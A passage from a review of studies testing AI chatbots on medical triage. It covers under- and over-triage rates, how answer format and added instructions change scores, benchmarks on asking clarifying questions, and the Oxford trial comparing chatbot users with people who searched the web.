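With the original prompt, the newer models sent every patient with measurements to the emergency department, whereas ChatGPT Health had failed to do so in 18 of 32 answers. This is the clearest sign that the January product had a real weakness, because the messages in these vignettes contained the evidence of danger. In the symptoms-only asthma case, most answers in every format recommended less urgent care than the emergency department, but the replication's auditor disputed the reference answer for that patient.

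### How "be seen today" became a miss

A prose answer has to be converted into a lettered category before it can be marked right or wrong. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to do this, and instructed them to score the main recommendation and ignore advice that applied only if something else happened.

Chatbots typically told the patient with diabetes who reported only symptoms that this looked like ketoacidosis. They advised the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or if no check was possible. The judges often treated "be seen today" as the main recommendation and the emergency department as a contingency. The scale has no letter for the same day, only C for 24 to 48 hours and D for immediately, so they rated these answers C, which counts as under-triage for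 an emergency.

All the prose answers that counted as under-triage were of this kind, and none told the patient to wait more than two days. On a scale like the one Bean and colleagues used, they would probably have counted as urgent primary care, one step below the emergency department. The letter C covers both this advice and a suggestion to book an appointment for the day after tomorrow, although the difference could be very large for a patient with ketoacidosis.

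The advice is not perfectly safe either. A patient with a ketone meter who follows it will reach the hospital within hours if the readings are high, but a patient who notices only the word "today" might finish the working day first. Tests on written cases cannot determine whether real users carry out such conditional instructions.

Across all 60 cases, a keyword search of the 720 prose answers to the patient-style messages found that 60% made more urgent care depend on information the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. The Mount Sinai instructions prohibited such questions, and the questions went unanswered in the replication, so neither test included the patient's reply that a nurse on a telephone line would have waited for.

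The physician audited 24 prose answers, chosen to include many that the judges had disagreed about. On the 15 most contested answers, the physician's reading of the model's recommendation always matched that of at least one judge. The physician disagreed mostly with the reference answers, and chose a disposition within the benchmark's accepted range for only 6 of those 15. The physician rated 20 of 23 answers clinically safe, including both of the sampled answers to the emergency vignettes, and considered C the appropriate level for those two.

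This is evidence that part of the measured error is disagreement between clinicians. But it is the view of one physician, a co-author of the replication, on a small sample that the team picked for its difficulty. The three Mount Sinai physicians had agreed closely that these patients needed the emergency department.

### What the replication leaves open

The replication did not test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in Australia. It ran the six models through their developers' programming interfaces, without the settings and safeguards that a company adds to a consumer product. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore compared their results with ChatGPT Health's released answers to the same four basic variants. One of those answers fell below D. One miss in four is too little data to estimate a rate, so the comparison does not rule out a problem with the product.

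The main replication also did not cover all 16 variants, so it may have missed some under-triage. In a smaller check, the team ran every variant of the two symptoms-only emergencies on two models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. For ketoacidosis, Claude Opus 4.6 did so in all eight variants without a remark that could sway it, but in only one of the eight with such a remark. The basic variants used in the main replication contain no such remarks.

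The models also answered separately in each format. A model that writes "be seen today" in prose and "D" as a letter may be giving the same advice in two forms, or the demand for a single letter may have made it more cautious. The difference could possibly come from rounding. A model that favours same-day care has to round to C or D when it can give only a letter. The six models seem to have rounded up to D, whereas the judges who classified the prose rounded down to C. The replication shows that the measured rate depends on the format, but it cannot show how much of the change lies in the advice itself.

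An earlier experiment by the same team had found the opposite. In the team's own asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it answered in prose. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to all 25. Both Claude models recommended emergency care every time in either format. The team first argued from these results that natural conversation corrects a model's triage errors, but withdrew that claim and changed the paper's title after the fuller replication. Together, the two experiments suggest that requiring a single letter can cause misses in one vignette and prevent them in another.

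### What a triage instruction can do

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tried adding an instruction before the patient-style messages. They told the model to act as an experienced frontline clinician, to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon someone must see the patient, and then to choose one of four dispositions. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% accuracy and GPT-5.4 reached 88.3%, the two highest scores in the paper.

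| Model | Prose answer, no instruction | One letter, no instruction | With the triage instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 74.2% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 85.8% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, extended thinking | 77.1% | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 76.7% | 85.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.7% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.8% | 81.7% | 66.7% |

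The OpenAI models scored much higher with the instruction than in their prose answers, but the instruction also made them choose from a fixed list. GPT-5.3 Instant gained only 3.3 percentage points (two cases out of 60) over the one-letter format. Both Gemini models did worse with the instruction. The Claude models scored higher with it when they answered without extended thinking (86.7% for Opus and 85.0% for Sonnet), which the team offers only as a lead for further study.

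Each figure in the last column is the overall accuracy from a single run, and overall accuracy can rise while a model misses more emergencies. The same wording can improve one model and make another considerably worse, so companies and hospitals that deploy these models need to test an assistant's instructions again whenever they change the model behind it.

### Psychiatric emergencies across 15 chatbots

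The Mount Sinai team had few psychiatric cases with a single right answer, and ChatGPT Health seldom under-triaged those. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) examined psychiatric triage much more thoroughly in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. They combined types of illness, such as depression, psychosis and eating disorders, with types of risk, such as suicide, self-neglect and danger to children. For each of 28 combinations, they had GPT-5.4 write four vignettes, one at each level of urgency, and a psychiatrist checked all 112.

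Claude Opus 4.6 then turned each vignette into a message from the patient or from someone close to them, such as a partner. The messages contained every fact needed for triage and had a median length of 564 words. The 15 chatbots came from eight developers, and the instructions given to the chatbots defined four levels of urgency: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate assessment.

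The chatbots recognised 94.4% of the emergencies. They under-triaged 23 of 415, each time advising assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The average under-triage rate was 5.5% (confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). The interval is wide because the answers cluster around a small number of cases and chatbots. In the missed cases, the chatbots often noted that the person was deteriorating badly or could no longer keep safe, but chose a lower level of urgency because there was no active suicidal intent or violence. ChatGPT Health's explanations of the asthma case similarly gave one reassuring feature more weight than the danger signs.

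The other 763 of the 786 wrong answers were over-triage. Accuracy was 46.2% for routine cases, 52.4% for those needing assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and 19.6% for those needing it within a week. Four chatbots got none of the 28 one-week cases right. One of them, GPT-4o, caught every emergency but had the lowest overall accuracy, at 42.0%.

Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots mostly agreed on which cases were more urgent than others, but differed in where they drew the lines between urgency levels. The team used one set of messages to work out a correction to each chatbot's lines. The corrections also improved accuracy on a second, reworded set without reducing the share of emergencies caught. Some over-triage may therefore be avoidable without missing more emergencies, although the second set described the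 same 112 patients, and new patients would be a harder test.

The reference answers are less reliable here than in general medicine. Fifty clinicians rated the vignettes, and any two of them agreed on the urgency level 63% of the time. A clinician and a chatbot agreed nearly as often, at 58%. Most of the clinicians' specialties were unknown, and only one clinician was recorded as a psychiatrist. For vignettes that at least three-quarters of the clinicians rated as emergencies, the chatbots rated the urgency too low 8.1% of the time.

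Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested a version in which the instructions did not mention triage or its levels, and the chatbot gave a one-sentence recommendation. Emergency sensitivity was 96.2%, so this format did not produce the jump in misses that Fraile Navarro and colleagues saw with prose. Psychiatric cases may prompt more caution than asthma does, but the scoring rules also differed. The judge model in the psychiatric study classified each answer by the most urgent action it recommended, while the judges in the replication had to ignore conditional advice. "See someone today, and go to the emergency department if it gets worse" could therefore count as emergency advice in one study and as a miss in the other.

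The UK AI Security Institute funded the study through a grant programme but did not conduct it. Two of the authors work for Microsoft, which sells a competing health assistant and paid for the clinicians' ratings. The 15 chatbots do not include Microsoft's product. The study accessed all the chatbots through programming interfaces, so the results do not show what a consumer app would have displayed.

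### Other products and newer models

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, gave the Mount Sinai vignettes to OpenEvidence, a retrieval system for physicians. According to Weilnhammer and colleagues, it under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies overall, 25% when the message gave only symptoms and none when it included measurements. The exam-style prompt therefore did not make ChatGPT Health's failures on patients with measurements inevitable, since another finished product avoided them under the same test.

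Most of ChatGPT Health's misses involved lung conditions. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of consumer chatbots on these conditions in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. In July 2026, they put 150 respiratory questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 through the chatbots' public websites. Respiratory physicians scored the prose answers without knowing which chatbot had written them, using criteria set in advance that listed every acceptable recommendation.

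Of the 50 questions that called for emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. This is probably the best available estimate for ordinary use of a general chatbot, since the test used real websites and free-form answers, which physicians scored. However, the test covered only one branch of medicine, and ChatGPT-5.5's 8% represents just four questions. ChatGPT-5.5 also gave unacceptable answers to four other emergency questions. These answers did not count as under-triage, possibly because they recommended no clear level of care.

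We found no triage test of a model released since September 2026, though one may well exist. The newest models in a published triage test appear to be GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, in *ELICITED* (2026), which gives the models information about each patient in stages. Both models' stated confidence was lower when they made a severe under-triage error, so developers could perhaps use low confidence as a signal to involve a clinician. Among earlier systems, ChatGPT Health's stated confidence did not predict whether it was right about a given case, and the 15 psychiatric chatbots gave high confidence ratings for all 23 emergencies they missed.

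## Do they ask enough before advising?

Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health a full case in one message and told it not to ask questions. In real conversations, people generally leave needed details out of their first message, partly because they do not know which ones matter, according to *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of health conversations with chatbots.

Hua and colleagues introduce their benchmark, CARE-BENCH, with a user who types "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" If the user also has weakness on one side of the body, they may be having a stroke and need emergency care. If they skipped a meal, recovered quickly and have no red flags, brief self-care advice may be enough. The message fits both cases, so the assistant cannot yet choose a level of care. It should ask a question and suggest a short precaution, such as sitting down.

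A question is worth asking if one of its possible answers would change the advice. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of online consultations, includes rules for asking questions. The assistant should normally ask one core question per turn, choosing the one most likely to change the triage or treatment. It may check up to four red flags in one message, and the patient can answer "none of these". It should stop asking once it knows enough.

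By contrast, when Hua and colleagues sent ChatGPT-5.5 the message about dizziness in May 2026, it first told the user to sit or lie down, sip water and eat something light. It then listed about a dozen symptoms that should prompt a 911 call, went through some common causes, and asked questions only at the end.

Each part of that reply is reasonable, but a dizzy person may stop reading after the first paragraph, feel reassured and close the chat without mentioning the numb arm. The 911 list is a form of safety-netting (telling patients which changes should make them seek more urgent care). It protects users who read it and recognise a symptom, but it does less for someone who doesn't connect their dizziness with a medicine they recently started.

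### Five hundred cases, told in stages

CARE-BENCH tests whether a model recognises when it needs to ask. It has 500 cases, each of which unfolds in one to three stages, for a total of 1,059. At each stage the model sees everything the patient has disclosed so far and writes a reply. The reference answer is one of four actions:

- ask for missing information
- advise self-care or monitoring
- recommend non-urgent professional care
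- recommend urgent care, which includes same-day and emergency care

In one published case, a patient reports recent severe abdominal pain, continuing back pain and frequent urination. At the next stage, the patient adds that a clinic found blood in their urine and that they feel faint when standing up, and the reference answer is urgent care. Asking for more information is the right action at 281 of the 500 first stages and at none of the third stages, most of which call for urgent care.

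The team drew the cases from online medical consultations, mock GP appointments and patient messages for which clinicians had written follow-up questions. GPT-5.5 rewrote each source as a series of disclosures. Human reviewers then screened the cases it flagged as doubtful.

Hua and colleagues evaluated 11 models on 269 stages they had set aside for testing. Each model answered once with only the patient's words and once with a short added instruction. The instruction was to answer briefly and safely, give the appropriate next action now, and ask targeted questions only when the model needed more information to decide.

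GPT-5.5 also coded the free-text replies. It was given the patient's words and the reply, but not the reference answer, and was asked to record the strongest action the reply told the patient to take now. A reply that recommended professional care and also asked questions counted as recommending care. Urgent advice did not count if it depended on a symptom the patient did not have. This scoring choice produced many of the misses in the replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues.

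### One question asked in three that were needed

The benchmark's main score is macro-F1, which combines two measures for each action. Precision is how often the action was correct when the model chose it. Recall is how often the model chose the action at stages that required it. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. For example, a precision of 72% and a recall of 34% give an F1 of 46%, compared with an ordinary average of 53%.

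Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the four actions, here on a scale from 0 to 100. A model that always recommended a routine appointment would have an accuracy of 35% (95 of the 269 stages) but a macro-F1 of only 13.

The models scored between 31.2 and 50.4 without the instruction and between 46.9 and 63.4 with it, and 10 of the 11 improved. The table shows how often the models chose the right action, averaged across all 11.

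| Right action | Stages | Chosen without the instruction | Chosen with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for information | 74 | 19.0% | 33.5% |
| Self-care or monitoring | 49 | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| Non-urgent professional care | 95 | 47.8% | 73.4% |
| Urgent care | 51 | 72.9% | 75.8% |

Even with an instruction that mentioned asking, the models skipped the needed question about two times in three. Their most common mistake was recommending a non-urgent appointment too early, which they did in 282 of 814 replies without the instruction and in 338 with it. The instruction made premature self-care and urgent advice less common, but some of those mistakes seem to have been replaced by premature appointment recommendations.

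The models also asked at the wrong times. Without the instruction, only about a third of the replies counted as asking came before the patient had said enough. With it, the share rose to 72%. Unnecessary questions can also do harm, because a patient who has already described an emergency needs to be told so at once.

Hua and colleagues then scored only the last stage of each case, when the patient has disclosed everything. This analysis used the 62 cases in the public half of the test set. With the instruction, average accuracy was 73.9% at the last stage and 58.4% across all stages, partly because few last stages call for a question. The models got every stage right in only 34.9% of the cases, so a benchmark that scores only the complete case misses many earlier errors.

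### Opposite errors from the same instruction

The models differed greatly in the kinds of error they made. The table gives the number of errors for three of the models, without and with the instruction. Missed care means recommending no professional care to a patient who needed it, urgently or not. Unnecessary care means recommending professional care when the model should have asked a question or advised self-care.

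| Model | Missed care (of 146 stages) | Unnecessary care (of 123) | Missed urgent care (of 51) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34 → 8 | 53 → 70 | 8 → 5 | 46.2 → 50.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 115 → 93 | 8 → 18 | 23 → 19 | 34.6 → 46.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 → 26 | 76 → 43 | 8 → 12 | 44.5 → 63.4 |

With the instruction, GPT-5.5 seldom missed a patient who needed care, but it recommended care at more than half of the stages where care was not needed. Gemini Pro made few unnecessary recommendations but missed most of the patients who needed care. Some of its misses may be less alarming than they sound, because a reply that only asked another question also counted as a miss.

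The instruction made GPT-5.5 recommend care more often and Claude Haiku 4.5 less often. Haiku's macro-F1 rose by 18.9 points to the highest in the test, but it missed the need for urgent care at 12 stages, up from eight. A hospital that chose a model by macro-F1 would therefore pick Haiku, which missed more than twice as many urgent stages as GPT-5.5.

A chatbot that recommends care more readily will miss fewer patients who need it but send more who don't. A good question can reduce both errors, because the answer separates patients whose first messages look the same. This is the main reason to treat clarifying questions as a matter of safety as well as good manners.

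### How far to trust the scores

The cases are tidier than real conversations because every patient cooperates and discloses the next fact on schedule, whatever the model says. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether a poor reply would have ended the exchange. Whether a reply counts as asking or advising is also a matter of judgement. A doctoral candidate in public health and a medical trainee decided the doubtful cases, and other clinicians might have decided differently.

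GPT-5.5 drafted the cases and coded the replies, and it was also one of the 11 models tested. This does not seem to have helped it, since it ranked eighth with the instruction. Two human reviewers checked its coding of 120 replies. One agreed with it on 95.0% and the other on 85.0%, and they agreed with each other on 90.0%. Coding errors are therefore unlikely to explain why the models skipped two-thirds of the needed questions.

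The length limit is a greater concern. The team capped replies at 300 tokens, or roughly 225 words, because it reasoned that a sick person would not read much more. It estimates that a higher limit might have improved the scores of up to 9.1% of the replies, and 29.2% of those from HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model that did badly. But that check covered only replies that advised too little. The benchmark ranks asking questions below every kind of advice, so the check could not detect a reply that gave self-care tips but was cut off before its closing questions. Without the cap, the models might have asked questions a little more often than the scores suggest.

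### Asking first and asking the right thing

A smaller experiment looked more closely at the start of the conversation. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) scripted four patients whose first messages were short and vague. One was vomiting and suspected food poisoning, but later mentioned thirst, a "sugar problem", a skipped injection and odd breathing, which together suggest diabetic ketoacidosis. Another thought they had pulled a leg muscle, but had one swollen calf after a long journey and took hormonal contraception, so a blood clot was possible.

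The team gave the scripts to three models that approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the models gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything. Eight of the 12 replies also contained at least three useful questions, so the problem was often that the advice came too early. The models did much better with "chest hurt", where all three opened with emergency warnings and questions. Self-care advice came first mainly when the complaint sounded harmless.

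The researchers then added an instruction to ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency before giving any advice. After that, no first reply gave self-care advice. But in a second version of the test, where a simulated patient revealed clinical facts only in answer to a question, the instruction did not help uncover the diabetes. The diabetes came up before the patient's scripted remark about skipping insulin in one of three runs without the instruction and none of three with it. In the calf case, the long car ride came up in all six runs.

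All the models recognised the danger once they heard about the insulin, so they had the medical knowledge but did not ask the question they needed to apply it. The numbers are very small, with one run per model and condition. The experiment also included no patients with harmless illnesses, so it cannot show how much extra questioning people with ordinary stomach bugs would face.

Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues at Amazon found the same weakness on a much larger scale in *PatientAgentBench* (2026). They tested 10 models in 1,200 conversations each with simulated patients. The models could see the patient's medical record and had tools for tasks such as booking appointments, but they had to find out the patient's current problem by talking. Their standard instructions already told them to ask clarifying questions when needed.

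Two AI models graded the conversations. On triage, which included gathering enough information before acting, pass rates ranged from 32% for the weakest assistants to 88% for Claude Opus 4.8. Nearly all the assistants reliably escalated clear emergencies. Their main fault was recommending a level of care without asking enough, and they were especially likely to process requests such as prescription refills without asking any clinical questions. Triage scores fell most with patients who were terse, stoic or sceptical.

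The two graders, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were also among the models tested, so small differences at the top of the ranking mean little. Their triage scores were within one point of the clinicians' average, on a five-point scale, in 84% of the conversations that clinicians also scored. The graders tended to be stricter than the clinicians, so the pass rates may be somewhat low. Vatanparvar and colleagues also rewrote the assistant's instructions to include clinical screening, and pass rates rose to nearly 99% on every dimension. They based those instructions on the benchmark's findings, so part of the gain may not carry over to other patients.

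### Advice that leaves something out

Advice can also be dangerously incomplete when the model has all the facts. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested this with questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. The latest version, from 2026, uses 100 rewritten cases from 10 specialties and ten variants of each, for 1,100 tasks in total. The researchers added missing details so that each case could stand on its own.

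For each case, the researchers compiled a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or arranging follow-up. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists in the field, rated how appropriate each action was and how much harm taking or omitting it could cause. An error counted as severe only if all three rated it severe. The researchers then used language models to compare each system's free-text plan with the list.

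Across 20 language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval, following the advice could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, meaning that the plan lacked a needed action, such as a critical test, not that the model failed to ask a question. A plan with an important step missing can look complete to a patient without medical training.

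Doing nothing had the potential to cause severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems. This comparison favours using the tools when the alternative is no specialist advice, but it is weak evidence for someone with a headache who could telephone a nurse. The rates also don't predict how many patients would be injured. The grading counted an action as omitted if the plan only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the plan might have supplied. A patient reading it alone would be less likely to do so.

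### A chatbot designed to ask

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google that tested whether users mind a chatbot delaying its answer. The 163 participants brought their own health questions. In the first study, eight of ten participants preferred a chatbot that asked questions for several turns before answering to one that answered immediately.

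The second study used a version that gave long answers with questions scattered through them or at the end. Only one of ten participants answered those questions directly. Some did not notice them, and one took them as "rhetorical questions to consider". This result supports CARE-BENCH's decision not to give full credit for a question attached to advice, and it makes the closing questions in ChatGPT's reply about dizziness look less useful.

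The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash further training and revised instructions to make a "Wayfinding AI" that asked users about their circumstances. Its questions appeared in the main column of the conversation, while a separate column showed its best answer so far.

In the final study, 130 US adults, none of them health professionals, used both the Wayfinding AI and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order and without knowing which was which. The study excluded questions about mental health. In the conversations that participants chose to share, the first reply contained a specific clarifying question 87.7% of the time with the Wayfinding AI and 8.0% with ordinary Gemini. Conversations about the cause of symptoms averaged 4.96 turns with the Wayfinding AI and 3.29 with ordinary Gemini.

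In a direct comparison, participants found the Wayfinding AI more helpful, better tailored to their situation and better at understanding their goals, and they found its questions more relevant. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which chatbot they would choose next time. The study did not test the new layout separately from the new behaviour, so the layout may explain part of the improvement.

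People may like a chatbot's questions without getting better advice, but a much larger trial suggests that the questions improve diagnosis. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five chatbots. Those that conducted a dedicated symptom interview before suggesting a diagnosis were substantially more accurate than a baseline that let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do. The trial relied on users' own reports of what their illness turned out to be. Neither this trial nor the Google team's study measured whether the extra questions led people to the right level of care.

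## Do people make better decisions with a chatbot's help?

In a randomised trial at the University of Oxford, people who consulted a chatbot about a medical scenario chose the right level of care no more often than people who looked things up in their usual way. Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024 and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The chatbots did much better when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly.

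### The Oxford trial

The team recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and matched each group to the make-up of the national population. Each participant worked through up to two of ten scenarios and answered as if the illness were their own. In one, they were a 20-year-old student who suddenly got a very severe headache at the cinema. Others involved a blood clot in the lung, gallstones, pneumonia, anaemia and a common cold. Each scenario also included details about the person's life and habits that had nothing to do with the illness, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

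They then had to choose the healthcare service they needed, on the five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and name every medical condition that had influenced their choice. Four doctors who did not know the reference answers listed the conditions they would consider, and a participant's answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' lists.

The team randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before answering), and did not know which model they had. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website. Each group supplied 600 responses. Separately, the researchers gave the models the full text of each scenario and asked them the same two questions.

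| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right disposition | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

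On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. Across all four groups, participants chose the right disposition 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group on this measure.

The control group was clearly better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant one. If about a third of the chatbot users' answers were right, a little under half of the control group's were. The control group also more often named the dangerous conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

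Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was. GPT-4o users made slightly more urgent choices than the control group, but the difference could be due to chance. With 600 responses per group, the trial could easily have missed an improvement of four or five percentage points, so it does not show that chatbots have no effect on people's choices. It does rule out a gain close to what the models' own scores would suggest.

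Even so, GPT-4o users were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends or family for medical purposes. People's satisfaction with a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that it improved their decision.

### Where the help got lost

The table shows two drops between what the models could identify and what participants answered. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, down from 95% when they were given the whole scenario. Participants then named a relevant condition in their final answers about half as often as the models had mentioned one.

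Missing information probably accounts for much of the drop from 95% to 69%. Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out some of the information needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, on their own or because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, although all of these details point towards gallstones. The sample is small, so the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about a third to 70%.

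Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which gave the model little room to suggest other causes. One seems to have held information back to check the chatbot's suggestions against it later.

The models also made mistakes in these conversations. In two, the model gave a correct answer at first but added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a single term in the participant's message that was not central to the scenario ("pre-eclampsia" and "Saudi Arabia"). One model recommended that a participant in Britain call part of a US telephone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

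The larger loss came after the model had mentioned a correct condition. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions. When a chatbot offers a few possibilities without making clear which one matters most, users have to decide for themselves, and they are badly placed to do so.

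Participants also judged the chatbot's reliability by how confident it sounded. One explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Confidence is a poor guide, because in other triage tests the chatbots' confidence ratings were often just as high when the chatbots were wrong.

The fall from 95% to below 34.5% concerns naming conditions, and the scoring probably exaggerates it. An answer counted as correct if any condition listed was right, with no penalty for wrong ones, so a model that gave a long list had an advantage over a participant who wrote down one or two. Naming the condition is also not essential to triage, since a person with a severe headache can go to an emergency department without having heard of a subarachnoid haemorrhage.

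The gap is much smaller for dispositions. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time, compared with about 43% for the people using them. Even if every participant had passed on the full scenario and followed the advice, 44% of their choices would still have been wrong by the doctors' standard. To be good triage assistants, these chatbots would therefore have needed to judge urgency better, as well as have better conversations with users.

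### Two people with the same headache

Two participants with the brain-haemorrhage scenario received opposite advice from GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but only one participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is among the most important warning signs of a bleed around the brain. If that detail changed the advice, the model was right to take it seriously. Its mistake was advising the other participant without asking how the headache had started.

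The word "suddenly" may not have been the cause, though. Each participant had one conversation, and a chatbot's answers vary, so the same message might have produced different advice on another attempt. The missing detail also shouldn't have mattered so much, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can be meningitis, which is also an emergency. Lying down in a dark room is dangerous advice for either illness.

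### Simulated patients did better than real ones

Researchers often test chatbots on simulated patients because recruiting people is slow and expensive. Bean and colleagues checked whether such a test would have predicted their results with real people. GPT-4o played the patient in each scenario, talked to one of the three models and then answered the same two questions. The researchers ran this ten times for each combination of model and scenario.

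The simulated patients chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten simulated patients got the disposition right or all ten got it wrong. When a scenario was easy for simulated patients, real people were only slightly more likely to choose the right disposition and no more likely to name a relevant condition.

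A simulated patient of this kind reports the scenario in an orderly way and understands the reply, so it avoids most of the obstacles that real users met. The high pass rates in later tests with simulated patients may therefore overstate how well people would do with the same assistant. But some of those tests, such as the one at Amazon, include terse or sceptical patients, so they are probably harder than this simple simulation. Exam questions were no better at predicting how well users would do. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on questions about the same conditions, while fewer than 20% of its users gave correct answers.

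### Old models and pretend patients

The most obvious objection to the trial is that it used models from 2024. Today's chatbots are far more capable, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with any of them. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably do better on medical tests and describe their results as a lower bound. They doubt that the improvement will carry over to real users, and think it might widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people achieve with it.

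The doubt is reasonable, because the 2024 models already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, which left little medical knowledge to add. The benchmark by Hua and colleagues also showed that newer models often fail to ask for missing details. But newer models may judge urgency better and may give one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities, and either change could help users directly. The trial's percentages should therefore not be quoted as the performance of a chatbot in late 2026, though the two places where help got lost are still the right ones to test.

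The participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone in real pain would presumably try harder. A real patient can say where it hurts without looking back at a text. But the participants had every relevant fact in front of them in writing, which real patients do not, and many still left some out. The control group was pretending too, so role-play alone cannot explain why the chatbots failed to help, though it could have hidden a benefit if people in all the groups were careless.

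The trial compared chatbots with searching the web. In 2024, a search for symptoms usually led British participants to a page on the NHS website. Search engines now often place an AI-written summary above the links, so a control group that uses no AI would be hard to recruit today. The trial had no group that spoke to a nurse or a doctor, so it doesn't show how chatbots compare with GPs, although a commentary in BJGP Life, an online magazine for GPs, joked that the results would relieve GPs who were worried about their jobs.

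The main article reports results only for all participants combined. A supplement breaks them down by sex and tests whether education, fluency in English, internet habits, medical expertise or experience with chatbots affected the results. The article does not report separate results by ethnicity or income. All participants spoke English and were comfortable enough online to take part in paid research on a website, so the study probably missed the people who would struggle most with a chatbot.

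### Better users or better questions

If much of the help gets lost in conversation, one remedy is to teach people to talk with chatbots more effectively, as Flashman (2026) argues in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*. Flashman, the chief digital officer of the British organisation Patient Safety Learning, writes that patients already use chatbots where they once used Google. Flashman concedes that the NHS has no obvious mandate to teach people how to use commercial products, but says it might still be sensible for it to help them do so safely.

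Simple advice could plausibly help, such as telling people to describe when and how their symptoms began, mention medicines and existing illnesses, and ask the chatbot what else it needs to know. But people leave out details they do not realise are important. A leaflet giving this advice cannot list every detail that matters for every illness, and it will mostly reach people who already look for such advice.

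Bean and colleagues put more of the responsibility on the software. Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important, and Bean and colleagues argue that a chatbot for patients needs the same skill. This position is stronger because one change to a widely used chatbot reaches everyone who uses it, including people who are frightened or in pain. The trial with Fitbit users is some evidence that the approach works, but it measured diagnoses. No study seems to have shown that either remedy leads more people to the right level of care.

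### A chatbot before the appointment

Google tested a chatbot called AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. AMIE interviewed patients up to five days before an urgent care appointment, as Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) describe in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. The preprint appeared in March 2026. In *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, Schaekermann (2026), one of the Google researchers who led the study, announced its publication in that journal in October.

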